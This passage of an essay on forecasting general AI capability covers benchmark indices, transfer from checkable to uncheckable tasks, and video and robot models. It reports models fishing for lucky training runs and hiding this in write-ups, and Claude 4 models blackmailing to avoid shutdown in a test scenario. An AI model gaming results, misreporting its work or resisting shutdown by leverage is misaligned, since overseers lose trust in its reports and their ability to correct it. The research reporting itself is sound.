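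**End of 2017 (17 to 27 percent).** The sentiment neuron had made it reasonable to think that predicting text could teach a network concepts nobody had labelled. It was too early to conclude that one network would learn many such concepts, or that larger networks would learn more. Radford and colleagues could have looked into the effect of size with little extra work. They had trained smaller networks on the same reviews while choosing their design, but compared only how well these predicted text. Fitting a linear classifier to each would have given a first idea of whether sentiment accuracy rose with size.

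**End of 2018 (23 to 45 percent).** A reader could expect one pretrained network to replace separate designs for most language tasks in English, and larger versions to do better, but could not yet expect useful work without labelled examples. GPT-1 had done four tasks before fine-tuning, and its scores on them had risen during training, but Radford and colleagues reported those scores for only one size of Transformer. Training two or three smaller versions on the same books and repeating the tests would have shown whether scores also rose with size. Of the experiments that needed little compute, this would have been the most valuable of the period, because it would have shown GPT-2's main result several months earlier.

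**February 2019 (30 to 62 percent).** After GPT-2, it was reasonable to think that a much larger model might do many tasks from a prompt. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight text-prediction tests without training on any of them, and the eighth used sentences in shuffled order. But OpenAI called its reading, translation and summaries "rudimentary", and nobody knew how much larger a model would have to be to do these tasks usefully.

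At this point, researchers could have varied the number of worked examples in the prompt and compared the scores, without any further training. OpenAI had included examples for translation and factual questions but reported no scores without them. Steady gains from more examples would have been a strong hint of how people would use GPT-3. Outsiders could have run this test only on the smallest model, where a failure would have meant little.

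### That it would come, by which method, and how soon

The claim that something like GPT-3 would exist by 2020 combines three forecasts, and the signs support them unequally.

The signs most strongly support the forecast that general systems would come eventually. From 2011 to 2019, new tasks took less and less work, with both images and text. This was also the safest forecast because it had no deadline.

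The evidence about method was much less clear, and it changed direction several times. In 2013 the best image features came from human labels. In December 2016 OpenAI hoped that practice on games and websites would lead to general ability. In May 2017 Conneau, Kiela and colleagues found, in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, that training on labelled pairs of sentences consistently beat skip-thought vectors across a wide range of tasks. They suggested that entailment labels might do for language what ImageNet had done for images. So a month after the sentiment neuron, a reader had good evidence that training on labels still worked better.

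That evidence was soon weakened when *An efficient framework for learning sentence representations* (2018) reported that a method using only unlabelled text beat Conneau's on most tasks. Even so, the GPT-1 paper said in June 2018 that it was unclear which training goal produced the most useful representations, since predicting text, translating and judging whether passages fit together had each worked best on different tasks. BERT, which read the words on both sides of a blank, had the better results after fine-tuning, and Radford and colleagues did not know whether GPT-2's additional data and larger model would make up for reading only from left to right. A forecaster in early 2019 could reasonably have favoured pretraining on large amounts of varied text, but had no firm grounds for choosing GPT-2's version of it over BERT's.

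The signs are least useful for predicting timing. GPT-1's records might have been 80 percent likely if something like GPT-3 was coming by 2020 and 75 percent likely if it was coming by 2030. The ratio is less than 1.1, so the records hardly help to choose between the two dates. The 60 percent used earlier was an average over every later date and the possibility that it would never come.

The error curves have the same weakness. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Banko and Brill, in which programs trained on a billion-word collection of text learned to choose between easily confused words. Their error also seems to have followed a power law, nearly two decades before GPT-3. In early 2019 the growth in computing power made a much larger language model likely within a couple of years, but forecasters could not tell from it whether that model would be large enough.

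## Whether language models improve at what they were not trained on

The most useful of the five questions about the early results was whether an ability was part of the training goal. In 2019 a reader could answer it for GPT-2, because OpenAI had described the training text. Outsiders can't answer it for a model released in late 2026, because companies now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task and don't publish a full list of those tasks.

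A forecaster can look for two indirect signs instead. The first is that models which do well on one test also do well on unrelated tests, which might mean that a single ability explains the scores. The second is that training models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, also makes them better at work that no program can check, such as choosing a research question.

### Summarizing many tests with one number

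Suppose three models take three tests and get these invented scores.

| Model | Programming | Law exam | Map reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 30 | 43 | 30 |
| B | 37 | 50 | 63 | 50 |
| C | 66 | 70 | 74 | 70 |
| Average | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The programming test is 10 points harder than the average test, and map reading is 10 points easier. After adjusting for this, a model's average predicts its scores well. Model A averages 30, so we would expect it to score 20 on programming, and it scored 17. The average accounts for about 96 percent of the variation between the models. Model C scored 6 points higher than expected on programming and 6 points lower on map reading, while A and B each scored 3 points lower on programming and 3 points higher on map reading. A second number for each model, measuring its relative strength in programming, would account for all the remaining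 variation.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

Real models rarely all take the same tests, so a plain average won't do. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets around this by estimating a capability for each model, together with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark:

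expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, we would expect those models to score 27 and 73 percent. With a slope of 0.3, we would expect 5 and 95 percent. An old model tested on easy benchmarks and a new one tested on hard benchmarks can be placed on the same scale, as long as enough other models were tested on both.

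Models that rank high on one test tend to rank high on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and still 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

Some of that agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, as Epoch AI points out. Suppose two models from 2024 score 20 and 30 on a law exam, and two from 2026 score 80 and 90. On map reading, the same four models score 30, 20, 90 and 80, in that order. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.6, even though in each year the model that is better at law is worse at map reading. A forecaster should therefore check how well the tests agree for models of about the same date.

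### What the first number leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the index, using only models with at least eight scores and only benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounted for about half the variation, far less than the 96 percent in the invented table. It does look like general capability, because it gave fairly similar weights to graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, games and software repair. Many scores were missing, however, and Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from the closest matches in the data, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

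Epoch compared the other components with components from random numbers to see which were real. Only the second stood out, and only slightly. Models that scored high on it were good at operating a computer and doing simulated office work, but bad at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the post's author immediately recognized this as a description of Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

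Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its models of 2024 and 2025 did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. This suggests a limit to how far skill at one kind of work spreads to another, but the evidence is weak because the component it rests on was barely distinguishable from noise.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analyzed the scores of 29 older language models on 27 tasks. Three factors fitted the data better than one: reasoning, comprehension, and the basic modelling of language. The three factors related differently to a model's size and to whether its developers had tuned it to follow instructions. If a single ability determined all the scores, anything that improved a model should have raised all three together.

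### Companies may be training for every test

A strong common factor could have two different causes. There may be one underlying ability, and a company that improves it makes its model better at everything. Or there may be many separate abilities, and companies pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Epoch's post calls these the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. Even in the contingent world, a newer model from a richer company would beat an older one on nearly every test, because more work went into each ability.

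The post concedes that benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds, which makes the common factor a poor leading indicator. If a forecaster thinks the factor is 95 percent likely in the deep world and 90 percent likely in the contingent one, the likelihood ratio is less than 1.06, so seeing the factor should hardly change her mind. The post finds somewhat better evidence for the contingent world in how much companies spend on training tasks for particular industries. But that spending doesn't settle the question, because training on those tasks might also improve performance on others.

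The recent speed-up in AI progress has the same ambiguity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities, as measured by the ECI, have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Much of this speed-up could reflect faster progress in programming and mathematics rather than general improvement, because most of the benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch's first component test one of those two fields.

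Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures that rely heavily on programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, where models write machine-learning programs without outside tools, a setup that companies had not been concentrating on. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data for comparison, so it may have missed a real acceleration.

*General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, objects more broadly that the index is like IQ, in that the size of each step depends on modelling assumptions. A rise from 130 to 150 therefore need not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 170. The essay adds that the tests depend heavily on the models. If people write new benchmarks around what current models can almost do, an index built from them will follow the work that developers and testers already care about.

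Epoch's post proposes telling the two worlds apart by testing models on something unusual that they could not have trained on and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. Someone should first write down each model's expected rank from its ECI, then run a private test on models released within a few months of one another. If ECI predicted the order on several such tests, the deep explanation would gain a lot of support. An order close to random would be strong evidence against it.

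Such tests are hard to arrange, because nobody outside a company knows what would be unusual for its model. The well-known tests may also be a biased sample, since people pay more attention to tests on which the best models do badly. The closest thing to such a test in late 2026 is probably Epoch's own office work. The six models that Hong found short of Epoch's standard for an employee included the two at the top of the ECI, so a high index doesn't guarantee useful work. To test the common factor, we would want to know whether those two did better than the other four.

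### Amodei and Sutskever on transfer

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the model's answer with the known one, and for code it can run a set of tests. Nobody has an equally reliable way to reward a good choice of research direction, and it might take years to find out whether the choice was good. Training can use the judgement of people or other models instead, but those judgements are slower to collect or easier to fool. If training on checkable tasks also makes models better at other tasks, companies won't have to solve this problem separately in every field.

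Dario Amodei thinks language models do improve at tasks they were not trained on. In February 2026 he told Patel that reinforcement learning is following the same path as pretraining, which generalized well only after OpenAI replaced GPT-1's novels with web pages for GPT-2. Reinforcement learning began with mathematics contests, he said, then moved on to code and now includes many other tasks. He described the aim as training on enough skills that the model generalizes to the rest. He said Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't".

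Even so, Amodei was less sure about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. He put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 percent, and said these tasks were his one fundamental doubt. Patel objected that someone who believed in generalization would not need to separate them from tasks that are easy to check. Amodei replied that generalization isn't all or nothing, and that models might master every checkable task and carry over many of the benefits, but not all, to the rest.

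Amodei's comparison with GPT-2 is a good one as far as variety goes, but the history of GPT-2 gives him less support than he suggests. GPT-2 got its variety from web pages, which already contained thousands of tasks that nobody had to prepare. For reinforcement learning, somebody has to build each environment and decide what to reward. In that respect the method is more like the network that learned decaNLP's ten labelled tasks in 2018 than like GPT-2. That resemblance doesn't show that Amodei is wrong, because training on many prepared tasks worked much better once researchers applied it to large pretrained models.

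Ilya Sutskever had expressed a very different view three months earlier. Sutskever worked on the sentiment neuron, GPT-1 and GPT-2 and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview, he said that today's models generalize dramatically worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and will probably have the better career. Sutskever suspected that companies choose training tasks partly to improve results on particular tests. This would explain why models can score highly on tests and still make elementary mistakes in ordinary work.

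Amodei and Sutskever agree that models, which train on trillions of words, need far more examples than people do. They disagree about what this means, and each runs a company built around his answer. Amodei calls the gap a puzzle but doubts that it matters. He thinks pretraining does part of what evolution did for the human brain, and that a trained model can adapt quickly to whatever is in its prompt. Sutskever thinks the gap shows that models lack something that more training of the same kind won't supply.

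### Experiments that control the training

Researchers can measure transfer directly if they do the training themselves. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues first tested more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved much in other subjects. Because those models differed in many ways, the team then ran a controlled experiment, training copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Some copies learned to imitate worked solutions, and others learned by reinforcement.

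The copies trained by reinforcement also improved in other subjects, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities. Imitation also changed the model's internal numbers much more. This supports Amodei, because the training data was the same and only the method differed. But the other subjects included programming and science questions, which also have checkable answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence of transfer between subjects than of transfer to work that is hard to score.

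Yue and colleagues asked in the same year whether reinforcement learning gives a model any new abilities at all (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*). They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, then

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

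Suppose a model solves one problem 10 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 80 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6 percent to 40 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning than the original models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had many. They concluded that the training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but hadn't added new kinds of reasoning, as learning from a stronger model's solutions could. Lucky guesses might explain some of the original models' advantage in mathematics,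 since a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess a numerical answer correctly. They are a less likely explanation in programming, where a guess seldom passes the tests.

In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia got a different result by training a small model for longer on a varied set of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed to solve no matter how many times it tried. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore result from the short, narrow training that was typical at the time.

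Even if this limit always held, it would matter less for generality than it seems to, because pretraining leaves a model able to do a great many things unreliably, and a method that made all of them reliable would be extremely useful. It is unclear whether training on mathematics makes a model more reliable at anything other than mathematics and closely related subjects.

An experiment could test Amodei's comparison fairly directly. Researchers would train copies of one pretrained model on 1, 5 or 25 kinds of checkable task, giving each copy the same total amount of training. Graders would then score essays and research plans without knowing which copy wrote them. If Amodei is right, the scores should rise with the number of kinds of task. If the scores stayed level, Sutskever's view would look much stronger.

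### Work that is hard to score

METR usually measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) also judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks.

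The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on these. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The designs had improved, though. METR rated the test designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. Designs could reach the bar without being useful to anyone, presumably because METR set it at acceptable work and the staff wanted something better.

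We can't conclude that judgement is improving more slowly than programming, because hours and verbal grades have no common scale. Going from clearly below a bar to just above it might be a small improvement or an enormous one. We also don't know what caused the improvement. Skill at programming may have carried over, or Anthropic may have trained its models on similar tasks, with people or other models as judges. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

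Evidence from real work has a similar weakness. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. But METR's original tasks were both easier to do and easier to check, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

The update gives forecasters a baseline. If time horizons grow another tenfold by the end of 2027 and METR's staff still find the test designs borderline, it will be hard to argue that skill at checkable tasks spreads widely. A large improvement in the designs would be less conclusive, because direct training could also produce it. Forecasters could count it as transfer only if they knew that the company had left this kind of work out of its training.

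### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tried to rule out direct training by testing models on a discovery they could not have read about. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong existing method for training a language model and asked them to invent a better one. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

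Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. GPT-5.6 Sol found a method that, on a generous reading, achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But the method made training much slower, and adjusting for the lost time reduces the figure to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Their notes show that the reruns were deliberate. Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

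Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did better but still failed to match the human method, even though they had probably seen the paper on it in their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. So the models lacked ideas, but they also had trouble making a known idea work.

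The models could measure their success on this task, so the result isn't evidence that models fail when answers can't be checked. The task was difficult because each check took a long training run and the solution had to be new. Epoch also set a high standard by comparing the models with a human method that had worked well enough to publish, and most researchers with the same 3,000 hours might not have matched it either. Because the target was a single discovery, the result is more useful as a baseline for later models than as a judgment of these. The test would be much more informative if Epoch repeated it with several discoveries, each more recent than the training data of the models tested.

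*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, another small study, gave agents two unpublished research questions without a measurable target. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

### How far trained behaviour carries over

The most detailed evidence from inside a company concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. Anthropic found that Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario where the model learns from a company's email that it will soon be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair.

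Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the problem mainly to safety training that worked well in conversations but did not transfer to situations where the model acted on its own with tools such as email. Nearly all of the relevant training had consisted of conversations.

The team then tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of bad behaviour on three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

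| Further training | Amount of text, in word pieces | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows matter most for transfer. In the advice data, a person with an ethical problem asks for help, and the model has no tools and nothing at stake. These conversations are quite unlike the tests, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text written to resemble the tests. It also gave the best results on a broader automated check of the model's behaviour, where training on situations like the tests had not reduced misbehaviour.

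The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the team left out this step, the rate of bad behaviour rose to 19 percent, almost as high as with no further training. More varied training data also helped. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the model improved somewhat faster on the tests when the team added descriptions of tools to ordinary conversations, even though it had no use for the tools.

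These results give some support to both sides of the argument about transfer. A small amount of well-chosen training carried over to a very different situation, which Amodei expects to see more often. Training that closely matched the test raised the score without much improving anything else, which is Sutskever's complaint.

However, the experiments don't show that a new skill can spread in this way. Claude could presumably already explain why blackmail was wrong, so the training may have made it act accordingly, much as reinforcement learning made Yue's models more reliable at problems they could already solve. The training on advice data also used examples instead of rewards. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

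An outsider could easily have misread the test scores of two models Anthropic released. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on situations that resembled the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on situations like the tests.

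## Signs outside text: video models and robots

If predicting text taught networks things that nobody had chosen to teach them, predicting video might do the same. OpenAI suggested in its 2017 post on the sentiment neuron that a network trained to predict the next frame in a large collection of videos might learn representations useful for recognizing objects, scenes and actions. For example, a network given video of a cup sliding toward the edge of a table will predict the next frames better if it represents the cup as an object about to fall.

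*Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2025) reports that a network trained this way learned effective representations, although about a quarter of its training samples were still images from ImageNet. That only matches where language research was in 2017. By 2019, GPT-2 could attempt a task when asked. The more interesting question is whether video models can do that too.

### Asking a video generator to do a task

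In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3, a video generator made by their employer, Google DeepMind. Given a picture to use as the first frame and a written instruction, Veo 3 produces an eight-second video. To get a drawing of the edges in a photograph, the researchers asked for an animation in which the edges turn into black outlines and everything else fades away. To have Veo 3 solve a maze, they asked for a red circle to slide along the white path to a green circle.

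They tried 62 such tasks twelve times each and judged the videos themselves. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph every time and traced edges 11 times out of 12. It marked out the separate objects in a photograph 4 times, got a mouse through a maze to some cheese twice, and added colour to a photograph successfully once. For seven tasks, they also measured performance on larger sets of pictures. The table gives four of these results, based on the best of ten attempts at each picture.

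| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing edges (score from 0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialist system |
| Marking out one to three large objects (score from 0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
| Lining up between one and nine animals without changing their number | 93% | 69% for guessing |
| Solving 5-by-5 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2, the previous model |

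Allowing ten attempts can greatly raise the chance of success. Someone guessing a number from one to nine has an 11 percent chance of being right on one guess, but a 69 percent chance of being right at least once in ten. If all the mazes were equally hard, a 78 percent success rate over ten attempts would mean about 14 percent on each attempt. The rate per attempt would be higher if some mazes were easier than others. A user also has to recognize which attempt is right. But on visual analogies that required rotating or reflecting an object, Veo 3 did worse than chance, and taking the most common answer from ten attempts lowered its score further.

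The improvement over Veo 2 is better evidence, because both models had the same number of attempts. Google announced the two models about five months apart. But Veo 3 may have differed from Veo 2 in size, data and design, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. A version of OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment for video would help forecasters, with several sizes of one model trained on the same clips and given the same tasks.

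### Right endings and wrong steps

Other researchers soon found weaknesses. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning. The model was promising over short stretches of video but weak at long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic, and the paper concluded that it was "not yet reliable" on its own. *TiViBench* (2025) reports that Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 sometimes crossed the walls of a maze even when the prompt forbade it.

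*Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) measured how often video models reach the right ending through wrong steps. Veo 3.1 reached the right final frame in 66 percent of cases and Sora 2 in 70 percent, but both scored below 30 percent when the whole video had to be correct. More than half of the right endings therefore came from videos with mistakes along the way. Such mistakes hardly matter for sharpening a photograph, but they matter a great deal for planning a robot's movements. Wiedemer and colleagues had already checked every frame of their mazes for illegal moves, so their maze scores don't have this problem.

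Good-looking video can also hide poor reasoning. On *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), the generator Kling 1.6 scored 77 percent for visual quality and 1.6 percent for reaching the right result. Kling 1.6 dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about the best current models, but the gap is a good reason not to judge a model's reasoning from a demonstration.

Training video models on puzzles helps up to a point. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) introduced programs that generate 150 kinds of visual puzzle, such as finding a key in a maze and taking it to the door of the same colour. After training on up to a million examples of 100 kinds, Wan2.2, an openly available video model, improved on both those kinds and kinds it had never seen. Both scores eventually stopped rising, with the model still scoring lower on the unfamiliar kinds and well below people on both.

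The group thought this pointed to limits in the design of current video models. *VBVR-Pro* (2026), a follow-up with 300 kinds of task, suggests another explanation, that more examples from the same few generators only repeat the same patterns. If so, adding new kinds of task would help more than adding examples. Training the same model separately on 50, 100 and 300 kinds of task, with the same total number of examples each time, would show which explanation is better.

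### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3 went beyond GPT-2 by making good use of examples in its prompt. In November 2026, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues reported in *Video models are in-context learners* that two independently developed video models, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, can do this too, without any change to their weights.

They made up some of the tasks so that the models could not have trained on them. One task changes the colours of a picture by this rule:

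new red = 255 − old blue

new green = old green

new blue = remainder of (old red + 128) ÷ 256

The rule changes a pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50 to one with red 205, green 100 and blue 72. The prompt always stated the rule in words, but without an example Omni 1.1 did no better than if it had left the picture alone. With still pictures, one example reduced the error in 31 of the 32 prompt arrangements tested, and four examples reduced it further in 28. With videos, four examples beat one in 20 of 32 arrangements.

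This rules out the simplest narrow explanation, that the model had seen the task in training, but it doesn't show what the model learns from an example. A finished picture helped nearly as much as a before-and-after pair, although nobody could work out the rule from the finished picture alone. Omni 1.1 may mainly have learned what the answer should look like. The researchers could test this by giving it examples that have similar colours but follow a different rule. If the error stayed low, the model would not be learning the rule from the examples.

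Some of the other tasks show progress since 2025. Veo 3 failed to colour surfaces by the direction they face, even with a colour key in the picture. With one example, both newer models made far fewer errors. Examples helped much less with reasoning. On 50 tasks from *VBVR-Pro*, the improvement was within the margin of error, and on some puzzles more examples made the results worse because the models mixed up scenes from different examples. Both models also still perform worse than specialist systems.

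Hochlehnert and colleagues compare this history to the path from GPT-1 to GPT-3, and the comparison is fair as far as the method goes. A forecaster might think their results 70 percent likely if one video model will replace most specialist vision systems by 2029, and 45 percent likely if it won't. The results would then multiply her odds of that replacement by about 1.6. She shouldn't go much higher without evidence about size. The researchers also don't know whether a model trained only on video would learn from examples in this way.

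### How a robot model turns words into movements

Veo 3 produced a convincing video of robot hands opening a jar in all twelve attempts, but it failed to produce a plausible one of robot arms folding a T-shirt. Even a perfect video would not specify how a real robot should move its motors. To control robots, companies use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera pictures and an instruction into movements. Google's Gemini Robotics is one, and the company Physical Intelligence has built a series of them, including π0.7, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *π0.7*.

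Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot to put a spoon in a drawer. The model receives the instruction, pictures from a camera at the front and one on each wrist, and the positions of the robot's joints. A network with 4 billion parameters, which started as Google's Gemma 3 model for pictures and text, turns all this into a representation. A smaller network uses it to refine random numbers, in five steps, into the next 50 movement commands. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these, then the model receives new pictures and joint positions and generates another 50. Most of the robots carry out 50 commands a second.

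The model trains largely on recordings of robots at work, many of them controlled by a person, and learns to predict the robots' movements much as a language model learns to predict the next word. A robot model must also avoid averaging different ways of doing a job. If the robot goes around a cup on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half, the average path runs straight into the cup. Starting from random numbers lets the model settle on one side.

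π0.7 also learns from bad recordings. Each one carries a quality score from 1 to 5, and users always ask for a 5. The prompt can also include a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image model generates.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes

The companies that sell these systems ran nearly all the tests below. According to *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence tested that model only in places absent from its training data. Most were mock homes, and three were real. Ai and colleagues tested a later model, π0.7, in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms, giving the robot 14 sequences of three to six instructions. π0.7 followed far more of them than the earlier models did.

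Other experiments in the paper are more informative about generality. In the training recordings, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When asked to do the opposite, π0.7 often could, while earlier models tended to repeat the familiar routine. It also folded a shirt with a pair of large, heavy arms, although its training data included no laundry done with those arms. It did about as well as skilled human operators on their first attempts with the same arms. For some unfamiliar jobs, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, a person had to coach it one step at a time. The team admits that the training data is so broad that they can't easily tell how new an instruction is.

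Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) offered the company's latest models to businesses, but customers still need their own data. They upload recordings of their task and fine-tune a model on them. The email company in 2018 also needed its own data, the five thousand labelled messages.

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, ran the largest test in homes. In September 2026 it rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the new model, Helix 2.5, completed 56 percent of the trials, compared with 9 percent for a version that was not pretrained on recordings of human behaviour. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials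 and reports that the evaluation was blind.

Figure's scoring was strict. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese news service 腾讯科技, reports that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to succeed at tidying, and that a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. The two versions had the same design and the same data for the three chores, so pretraining accounts for the difference. But a model without pretraining is a weak baseline, as it was for GPT-1.

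### Error curves for robot data

Language models could learn from the web, but nobody had an equivalent supply of recorded movements. Companies now hope to get one by filming people. Nvidia trained a robot model on more than 20,000 hours of video filmed from the wearer's point of view, and found that the error fell by about the same amount each time the hours doubled. Like the logarithmic gains from more photographs, that can't continue forever. More usefully, the error strongly predicted how well real robots did afterwards, a link to task success that the language curves of 2017 and 2018 had lacked.

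Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* also claims scaling laws for robots, but only for large enough models. Models with around a billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, a problem researchers had seen in language models only at around 10 million parameters. If this holds elsewhere, disappointing results from a small robot model are weak evidence of how a large one would perform.

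The variety of training data seems to matter as well as the quantity. Physical Intelligence found that, without pretraining, its model represented videos of people and recordings of robots entirely separately. As the robot data became larger and more diverse, the two representations began to overlap, and the model got better at using the videos of people. The π0.7 team likewise found that more diverse data improved performance, provided the prompts described the recordings in detail.

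*Introducing Index* describes an app through which Figure collects recordings from the public. Figure says it now gathers 35 minutes of human activity every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. At that rate it would match Nvidia's collection in less than ten hours. Figure also reports that its robots' success rises predictably with the amount of this data. All these curves come from companies with robots, chips or models to sell, and none is yet as well established as the curves for text.

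### What else could explain the robot results

Figure's robot had trained on all three of the test chores in other places. By "zero-shot," the company means that the homes and objects were new. No single chore made up more than 1.9 percent of the pretraining data, but that could still be a lot of practice, since 1.9 percent of a million hours is 19,000 hours. To find out whether the robot can do a new chore, Figure could leave one, such as making beds, out of all its training data and then test the robot on it in the same 30 homes.

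Companies may also show their best moments. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, released four hours of footage from the homes, which is much better than a short highlight reel. It is probably still a selection, because 420 trials would have to average 34 seconds each to fit into four hours, and putting away 13 toys surely takes longer. Within days, others in the industry were saying that the robot can't generalize at all, according to the technology outlet 极客公园, in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Outsiders could settle the matter by choosing the homes and chores in advance and publishing every trial. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) aims to assess such models more realistically on long household tasks, but independent tests of the newest commercial robots would be more useful.

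Some of the ability may come from language models. A language model rewrites the prompt before Veo 3 makes a video, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this rewriter probably solved their Sudoku puzzles. It is less likely to explain the maze results, because they found that a language model could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone. Running every task with and without the rewriter would give a fuller answer. π0.7 starts from a model already trained on pictures and text, and it could move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of a task in its training, only with help from the generated pictures.

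Ability borrowed from language models is not a separate sign for a forecaster, because it has the same cause as the progress in language, though it is just as useful to a customer. The most interesting exception is Helix 2.5, which began with random weights and learned only from Figure's own data, while its predecessor began with a model of pictures and text. If outsiders confirm Helix 2.5's results, those results will be evidence that pretraining works for movement without starting from a language model.

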